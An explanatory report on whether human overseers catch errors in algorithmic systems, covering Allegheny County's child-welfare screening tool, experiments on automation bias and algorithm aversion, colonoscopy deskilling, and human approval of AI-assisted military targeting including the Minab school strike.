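To see what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide, Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) used corrected data that the county supplied later. Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison, but chose a cut-off that kept the total number of investigations the same.

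Each cell shows the share of Black children investigated, then the share of white children, with the gap in percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues counted reports rather than children and compared reports involving a Black child with all other reports.

| Analysis | Staff before the tool | Tool alone (hypothetical) | Staff with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 52.5% and 41.2% (11.3) | 71.0% and 51.0% (20.0) | 61.8% and 52.8% (9.0) |
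| Stapleton and colleagues | 50.5% and 42.7% (7.8) | 67.9% and 50.0% (17.9) | 50.2% and 43.1% (7.1) |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 68% and 59% (9) | 66% and 51% (15) | 62% and 53% (9) |

In all three analyses, the gap was much smaller when staff decided than it would have been under the tool alone. But in the two later analyses, it was about as large as before the tool was introduced. Staff seem to have kept automation from widening the existing gap, rather than narrowing it.

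A smaller gap may also be no fairer, because more children in one group may need help. Accuracy figures do not settle this. In the original data, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and staff were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. An investigation counted as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months. Staff objected that removal is a poor test of their judgement, partly because the county's involvement makes removal more likely.

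### Why staff disagreed with the tool

Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Most said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services and too low if they did not. One caseworker wanted to dismiss a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Another wanted to investigate a mother accused of withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine, despite the low score, because the allegation was serious and there had been a similar one before.

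Staff also gave old records less weight. GroupLens (2022), a research lab, quotes a worker who said a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Black families tend to have more contact with the agencies whose records feed the tool, so discounting those records would narrow the racial gap even if nobody thought about race. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Five caseworkers, however, did consider racial bias in who gets reported.

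These explanations are plausible, but staff gave them about three years after the decisions in the data. The researchers had also shown staff the figures on racial gaps before asking about them. Staff may have worked out some of the reasons afterwards.

### Studies from other places

The same freedom to disagree can instead widen racial gaps. A 2019 study by Albright, summarised by Fogliato and colleagues, found that Kentucky judges who received risk scores for bail decisions overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely, and the racial gap grew.

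Child-protection staff can also dismiss scores that are right. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they said the tool relied too much on history and lacked context, and they rarely changed their minds. Allegheny's staff gave almost the same reasons. Those reasons are often sound, but a caseworker can give them to reject any unwelcome score, and Douglas County had no known scoring fault that would show when they were justified.

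The strongest evidence that such discretion can help children comes from a randomised trial in Colorado. In *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills studied 4,681 cases in a county with a similar tool. Teams of about five workers could consult the score for a randomly chosen set of families, but did not have to follow it. They looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions about those families.

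Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups, and those with the tool did not simply investigate more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group with no human decision-maker. The tool's lead developer co-led the research programme that included the trial, though the trial measured harm using hospital records rather than the agency's own decisions.

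The trial shows that giving a score to staff who have discretion can improve their decisions, but not that each override was right or that staff would have caught a technical fault.

### Allegheny's tool since the fault

In October 2026, the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use. The newest published evaluation appears to date from September 2023, and the county summarises it in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). Stanford University researchers compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported before the county began using the tool.

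Staff investigated slightly more children overall, with increases for those at high risk and decreases for those at low risk. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant. The pandemic and other policy changes make it hard to isolate the tool's effect. For example, the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18% for reports that didn't involve the tool. The county's summary doesn't include an override rate.

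The second version also changed the division of authority. It added a "low risk protocol" that makes dismissal the default for some low-scoring reports unless a supervisor overrides it. During the fault, the clearest corrections were of scores that were too low, and staff could open an investigation without overriding a default. Some of those corrections would now require a supervisor to overrule the software, so the wrong-score study cannot establish that staff would correct such errors as often today.

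### What might explain the overrides

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did well, but they studied past decisions and could not vary the conditions to test them.

The best-supported explanation is that staff had access to other information. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account. They could also look up the family's records and see the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. In the Colorado trial, teams with the score wrote different notes from teams without it, apparently paying more attention to family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances. The gains were greatest in complicated cases. But the trial varied access to the score, so it did not test how staff would perform without the other information.

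Experience from before the tool existed may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before they had the tool. This is the closest thing to a test of whether that experience matters, but senior staff may differ in other ways, and matching the score more closely is not necessarily a mistake.

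If the explanation is right, oversight could weaken as staff leave. At an assumed turnover of 20% a year, about 11% of the original staff would remain after ten years, which is how long Allegheny has used the tool. New staff could still learn to judge cases independently, especially if they always make a recommendation before running the score, as the caseworkers did in 2021. Nobody has tested whether that order made a difference in Allegheny. The supervisor, who makes the decision, sees the score and the recommendation together.

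De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had time to inspect the records, but they did not measure how long anyone spent on a report. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each decision and still did better with the score than without it, so a long review may not always be necessary. The score may have saved them time by summarising a family's history.

Staff may also have overruled wrong scores because supervisors were willing to accept disagreement, but this is untested. Staff described discussing uncertain cases across their desks, and supervisors set many mandatory labels aside. Yet the few mistaken labels are weak evidence that needing a supervisor's approval made staff more likely to go along with the tool. The county could investigate this by hiding the label, but not the score, on a random share of high-scoring reports. If staff then dismissed more of those reports,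 with no more harm to the children, the label would have been causing needless investigations. The fault hid 1,958 labels, which was similar to this experiment, but it also changed the scores, and the affected families were not chosen at random.

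## Experiments with people who may overrule a system

In an experiment, unlike in Allegheny County, researchers can choose who sees a wrong score and how much power those people have to reject it. They also usually know the right answer for every case. But participants have less at stake, and often less information, than a caseworker or a doctor at work.

### Two percentiles of control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how American high school students ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could also rely on a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus.

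The first study had 288 participants at a university laboratory. When people had to take the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. That rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted change.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
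|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Cutting the limit on adjustments to the forecast from 10 percentiles to 2 had no detectable effect on how many people chose the model, and participants didn't adjust forecasts as much as they were allowed to. Someone who always moved the forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would reduce the average error only from 17.5 to about 15.5, and a forecast that was wrong by 40 would still be wrong by 38. Participants wanted some control, but they seem not to have minded whether it was enough to correct a serious error.

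In a third study, 818 people made 10 forecasts under an arrangement they had not chosen. Those who could adjust the model were more satisfied than those who could not, and a 10-percentile limit satisfied them as much as complete freedom. They also thought better of the model afterwards. For the next round, 30% of them chose to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of people who had not been allowed to adjust it. (The second group had made no forecasts of their own, so nothing had reminded them of their own errors.)

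An employer could therefore win staff over to a system by giving them an override too limited to matter. Staff reports of feeling in control are poor evidence that they have real authority.

Dietvorst and colleagues see the effect as a benefit because people who used the model made better forecasts. That is reasonable when the model is better than the people and the aim is average accuracy. But an overseer's job is to catch and correct the system's serious errors, and a tight limit on changes prevents this. The participants were also not professional forecasters, and people with important information the model lacks might object more strongly to a limit.

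### When adjustments make forecasts worse

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same task to test whether human involvement makes people more willing to use an algorithm and whether it improves the result. Their 292 participants in Zurich, mostly students, chose between forecasts from the model and forecasts from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. After choosing, 184 randomly selected participants could change each forecast as much as they liked, while the other 108 had to submit it unchanged.

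Letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts raised the share of choices in its favour from 66% to 73%. It also made the submitted forecasts slightly less accurate, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

Participants changed 63% of the forecasts, so they were not simply rubber-stamping them, but they did not focus on the least accurate ones. They adjusted 60% of the forecasts that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones, and they made smaller adjustments to the very wrong forecasts.

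The most likely explanation is that participants saw the same facts as the model. A student who did far better than those facts suggested would be as hard for a person to predict as for an algorithm. Allegheny's staff, by contrast, had information that the score left out. Experts might have predicted better than students, and so might people who were told how their earlier changes had turned out. Sele and Chugunova gave no such feedback because many real users of algorithms don't get any either.

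The two sets of results are compatible because many of Dietvorst's participants would otherwise have relied on their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's. In the second round of the third study, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who chose to forecast alone, 20.3 for those who chose to adjust the model freely, 17.9 for those who accepted the 10-percentile limit, and 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. People chose these options themselves, so some of the differences in error may reflect differences between the people in each group.

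Neither experiment had a group that could only object, or one that could stop a forecast without replacing it. Sele and Chugunova compared having no power with a deciding role. Their figures suggest that a recording role would have produced better forecasts on this task than the deciding role did, since every recommendation would have stood and the error would have stayed near 17.4. The power to change a decision protects people only if the overseer's changes improve the system's decisions overall.

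A direct test would give some people a form for objections and others a button that blocks the decision, on a task where people have information the system lacks. It could also measure whether people search less carefully for errors when they know their objections will not change the decision.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers who study automation bias usually give people some wrong advice and count how many follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest example. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

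| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist was free to reject the suggestions. In the 12 cases where the suggestion was wrong, an inexperienced radiologist gave the correct rating only two or three times, and a very experienced one five or six times.

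The gap overstates the harm done by bad advice because it is measured against good advice, which helped readers, rather than against no advice. A product that was wrong in 30% of cases would also be unusual, though rarer errors might be harder to notice.

Two common remedies have had disappointing results, one of which is to provide explanations with the system's predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7%. With explanations it was 63.9%, not a statistically significant improvement.

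The other remedy is training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. The researchers had put errors into three of the suggestions given to half of the physicians, and AI-Rx reports that these errors swayed people. The bias therefore persisted after 20 hours of training, but the trial cannot show whether the training reduced it, because every participant had been trained.

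### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

An overseer who can halt a whole system has to notice that the system is failing, not just that one answer looks odd. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI's help. They made the AI less and less reliable during the experiment.

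Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the AI's reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to 0%, while the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer was an override. The physicians still got 58% of the cases right, which means they were not accepting its answers blindly. But they had done much better at the start, and Schlicker and colleagues found that their performance fell as the AI's did, even when they were more accurate than the AI. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in the last stage, which could have made the cases harder regardless of the AI and caused some of the final drop.

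By the end, the AI was wrong every time, but only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that it had got worse. A hospital that waited for complaints would therefore have heard from few of its physicians. When asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said the system had got worse.

The physicians' confidence in themselves also fell faster than their trust in the AI. This is a problem for oversight, because people who blame themselves for disagreeing with a system have little reason to overrule it.

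### Judging before seeing the answer

One group of physicians had to classify each heart sound before the AI's answer appeared, a technique called cognitive forcing. It did not help in this trial. In the final stage, they were right 52% of the time, against 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Green thought the technique promising, and the Dutch data protection authority suggests a version of it.

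The trial's two groups were small, drawn from 48 people, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm and better evidence that the technique is not enough by itself. It also tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

Seeing a system's answer first probably affects people's judgement. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast and could use it freely ended up an average of 8.2 percentiles away from it, compared with 18.7 for a group who made their forecasts without seeing the model's. Judging first keeps people's initial answer independent, but when the system then contradicts them, they may reconsider a correct answer as readily as a wrong one.

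Many systems don't require an independent answer from their users. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users see the prediction and press one button to validate it or another to modify it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct.

Having people record their own judgment before they see the system's produces a much better record of oversight, even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. If a physician writes "normal" and then signs the AI's "abnormal", the file shows that the AI changed the outcome. With RisCanvi's two buttons, a user who would have reached the same conclusion alone leaves the same record as one who gave the case no thought.

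### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a set of sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

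About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make people reject the biased AI more often than the fair one. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

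However, even when the AI's overall grades for the two applicants differed by two points, people chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They also found that people's own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices just as much with an AI as without one.

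A high override rate can be as misleading as a low one, because people can reject much of an AI's advice and still end up discriminating as it suggested. Suppose recruiters make 1,000 choices between a man and a woman and, left alone, would pick the woman 520 times. An AI that always recommends the man changes their minds in 50 of those 520 cases, so they now pick the woman 470 times. They have overridden the AI in 47% of their choices, but their slight preference for women has still become a slight preference for men.

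### Putting the employer first

Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed volunteers from the experiment and held workshops with them. The longer report on the project, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), found that participants generally put their employer's perspective before their own view of what was fair. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of their company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one German finance professional said.

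EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the European Commission's research service, presents this follow-up finding alongside the results from the full experiment, but only 13 people, all volunteers, took part in the follow-up. Participants in the experiment itself were choosing for their own pay, so it did not test loyalty to an employer.

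The interviews are still a useful warning that giving a person the final decision may not prevent biased outcomes. An overseer may notice that a system is biased and have the power to overrule it, but leave the result alone because the company seems to want it. This overseer lacks the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require, and better explanations or more time would not change that. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An employer could meet that request by telling staff to reject discriminatory recommendations even when they are profitable.

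### What written reasons leave out

The hiring and lending experiment gives grounds for doubting the written reasons that organisations often rely on to show that a person made up their own mind. The AI's grades influenced choices even after the researchers had accounted for the applicants' characteristics. A recruiter asked to justify one of those choices could truthfully cite the applicant's income, education or interview score, all of which were on the screen, without mentioning the grade. The recruiter might not even know that the grade had made a difference.

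A written reason is therefore evidence that someone could defend the decision, but it does not establish that they would have made it without the system. If the Home Office asked caseworkers to explain a sample of the recommendations they accept, it would not learn how many had looked for a reason only after seeing the recommendation.

Asking staff whether the system influenced them would help a little, but the physicians in the heart-sound trial were bad at judging even whether their AI still worked. Comparing decisions made with and without the system's output, as Gaudeul and colleagues did, is more reliable, though it would measure the system's influence on the office as a whole and not on a particular case.

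### Reputation and liability

Most experiments leave out some of the reasons workers have to agree or disagree with an algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model of a worker who wants to look skilled. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, overriding it would signal skill, so less skilled workers would have a reason to do it too. In the model, workers override even when their information is less accurate than the algorithm's. A worker who never overrides the algorithm may also find it hard to explain why the employer still needs them.

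The paper cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they overruled it, 90% of them performed worse than it did. Concern for reputation is only one possible cause. The minority who did no worse may have good grounds for their overrides. An agency that tracked each person's results could identify them and give their objections more weight.

The law may discourage doctors from overriding an AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who depart from an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, doctors with full authority to override an AI might still seldom use it. The radiologists and physicians in the experiments faced no such risk, so their results may understate how often doctors at work would accept a wrong answer.

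### Endoscopists after months with AI

Most of these experiments last an hour or two, but an organisation may use a system for years. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI after they had become used to it. A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel, and one measure of its quality is how often the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

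Four Polish centres began using AI to detect growths in late 2021. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a study that compared colonoscopies done there without AI, 795 from before that date and 648 from afterwards. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 procedures, found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

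The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the link with AI remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. The centres also randomly assigned the later examinations to be done with or without AI, so doctors could not have chosen the easier cases to do without it.

But the doctors' start date for using AI wasn't randomized, and something else may have changed that winter, such as their workload or their mix of patients. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and thought overreliance on AI was part of the cause. The fall could also reflect weaker attention rather than lost skill. A doctor used to on-screen prompts may search less carefully when there aren't any, and might recover after a few weeks without prompts.

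Other evidence suggests the opposite. An editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal about colonoscopy with AI. The effect on doctors' skills may depend on how a hospital uses the software, and one before-and-after comparison of 19 doctors cannot show that it is general.

If the effect is real, it weakens a halting role in a way that a job description would not show. Aghion and Tirole's model already suggests that an overseer will check a reliable system less, but that overseer could resume checking whenever it became worthwhile, whereas one who has lost the skill could not. Switching off a faulty AI would also return the work to people who do it less well than they did before the AI arrived. A hospital could monitor this loss of skill by continuing to do some examinations without AI and tracking how many adenomas its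 doctors find in them.

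## Human approval in military targeting

Participants in these experiments could see most of what they were judging, but an officer who approves an air strike comes in late in the process, after other people and software have picked the target and decided which evidence to show the officer. Like ICE and the health insurers, armies and their suppliers usually answer critics by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

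### Five steps from finding to striking

Military procedures differ, but most targeting includes five steps: finding a possible target, nominating it for attack, checking that it is lawful, approving the strike and carrying it out. The table shows who reportedly did what in Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza and in the US military's use of the Maven Smart System against Iran.

| Step | Lavender, according to Israeli officers | Maven, according to press reports |
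|---|---|---|
| Finding | Software scored people on how likely they were to be militants | Analysts and software combined satellite images, radar and other intelligence |
| Nominating | Software listed everyone above a threshold | Maven recommended sites, including some from older target lists |
| Checking | An officer took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person was a man | Lawyers and other reviewers were supposed to go over the list |
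| Approving | An officer | An officer or commander |
| Striking | Air crews, often at the person's home | Air and missile crews |

In both cases the fourth step is human approval. The approver can refuse a target but has little say over which targets are put forward, much like the Home Office caseworkers who answer yes or no on files that IPIC has selected. The approver also depends on the third step, because someone who sees only a summary cannot assess the information behind it.

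### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The main account of Lavender is a report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, *‘Lavender’: The AI machine directing Israel’s bombing spree in Gaza*, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why the system had picked each person.

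One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said they usually checked only that the target was male, since a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check can't detect men who were marked wrongly. If Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 were women (the number of women is invented), the check would remove the five women and leave the 95 men on the list.

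The Israeli army denied most of this. In a statement the Guardian published, it said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts partly describe different things, since the army cited its rules while the officers described what they had done in the first weeks of the war. Testimony from six people with first-hand knowledge is fairly strong evidence of a practice, but outsiders cannot check how common it was, and the error rate comes from an unpublished internal sample. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam judges would not accept a written procedure as proof that staff had followed it. No court has asked the Israeli army to show that its officers followed the rules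 when approving Lavender's targets.

Lack of time does not quite explain the 20-second approvals, given the officer's own figures. Fifty approvals at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes, which left time for a longer look at each person unless other duties filled the rest of the shift. The officers described constant pressure to produce more targets and an instruction that they need not look further. Under those conditions, giving officers more hours might not lead to longer reviews.

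### How the pace of strikes limits each approval

The pace of strikes in the war on Iran may have limited human review of targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces, aided by Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the 24 hours after the war began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. That averages roughly 400 a day after the first day. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review each target.

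Public accounts do not include the number of reviewers, so outsiders cannot calculate how long an approval took. They can, however, calculate an upper limit on the average time for any assumed number of reviewers. If N reviewers each have H hours and must review S targets, the average cannot exceed N × H / S hours. If every target needs two reviewers, the limit is half that.

The next table assumes 1,000 targets, reviewers who work 12 hours and do nothing else, and no review before the day of the strikes. I chose these figures and conditions for the example, and they are not facts about the campaign.

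| Reviewers | Longest average, one reviewer per target | Longest average, two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 5 | 3.6 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 20 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

Adding reviewers to check targets does not help if one commander must approve every target. That commander still has 43 seconds for each one, and in effect approves the reviewers' work rather than the strike.

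One of Maven's selling points is that it reduces staff. Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, the company that makes Maven, has said that the system let the Pentagon reduce the number of intelligence officers needed for targeting analysis from 2,000 to 20. On the same assumptions, 2,000 people could have spent up to 24 working hours on each target, compared with 14.4 minutes for 20 people. Much of the old work was presumably searching and copying that software can do equally well. The reduction is harmless only if the remaining officers still have time for the work that needs judgement.

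The most doubtful assumption is that all the review took place on the day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the US has compiled its list of Iranian targets over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise it, and that reviewers normally look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the 20 reviewers had two extra days, their maximum would rise to 43 minutes. But officials added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, according to a Washington Post report cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and those would have needed the most work.

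As with the insurers' doctors, a person limited to 43 seconds could not properly review a target, but might not do so even if allowed 43 minutes.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the sites struck on the first day. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other death counts range from 156 to more than 180. Using a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

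The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The US government has neither formally accepted responsibility nor published its findings. President Trump said "I don't think it was us", according to the Associated Press (2026), although unnamed officials had told reporters by March that a preliminary inquiry pointed to a US missile. KEYT reported that investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the delay on failures that went back years and needed more examination. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and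 according to O'Connor, the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

Information about the causes therefore comes from leaks, and the leaked explanations have changed over time. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. They said analysts had failed to notice changes in the satellite images or to record a school that an internet search would have found. They thought AI would have been less likely to make that mistake.

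By October, people involved in the internal review were giving Bloomberg a more critical account of the software. They said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

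These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left an old label in a database, software passed it on, and other people trusted the result. The October account deserves more weight on the last step because its sources took part in the review, while Albergotti's mostly described how such targeting normally works.

A much slower review might still have missed the mistake. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but that the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected. Albergotti points out that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E was low because the file was wrong, and an officer could have spent an hour reading it and approved the target with more confidence.

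Time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check information outside the file, by comparing new satellite images with old ones or searching for the address. Albergotti reports that a reviewer who noticed an anomaly could have asked for an image comparison, but that it is unclear whether anyone did. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County corrected wrong scores because they had information that the scores didn't include, but the approvers in this case may have had the same stale information as the software.

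### Palantir, Anthropic and the human decision

Nobody has publicly named the person who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a human made the decision. EconoTimes describes this as his own assessment, so it is not evidence of what happened. However, no report has suggested that Maven ordered or launched the attack.

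Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir denies there is any evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has also said that militaries decide how to use its targeting tools, according to MyJoyOnline. That second point is fair but incomplete, because Palantir designs what reviewers see first and would have been the one to build a screen showing the age of each satellite image beside the target. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

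Maven reportedly included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab.

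Amodei may well be right not to claim to know, since the military itself may lack the records. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about an earlier deadly strike, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI. If that is accurate, nobody can compare the errors in strikes that relied on AI with the errors in other strikes. A record that an officer approved the target would not help, because it would look the same whether or not the strike used AI.

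According to Reuters, the Pentagon nevertheless made Maven an official programme of record in a letter of 9 March, nine days after the strike. That status secures the system's long-term use.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. A ship's defences against incoming missiles, for example, may have to fire before anyone could approve the shot.

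The judgement may therefore come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use a weapon. The directive supports this judgement with rules on testing and training. Senior officials must also review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, once before development and again before the military fields them.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the phrase about human judgement. Later that year, Congress required the defence secretary to report any further change within 30 days, so another revision should become public. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether officials have applied the policy differently since Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026.

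For Minab, the directive's scope may matter more than its wording. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody has activated it. Maven falls outside that definition because it recommends targets and a person approves them, so the special reviews would not apply. The directive also does not set a minimum time for an approval or specify what the approver must have seen.

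According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk". A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied to a strike that an officer approved.

### The UN decision of November 2026

More than 100 countries have been pressing for new international law on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. They needed unanimous agreement and did not reach it. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia for the failure, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

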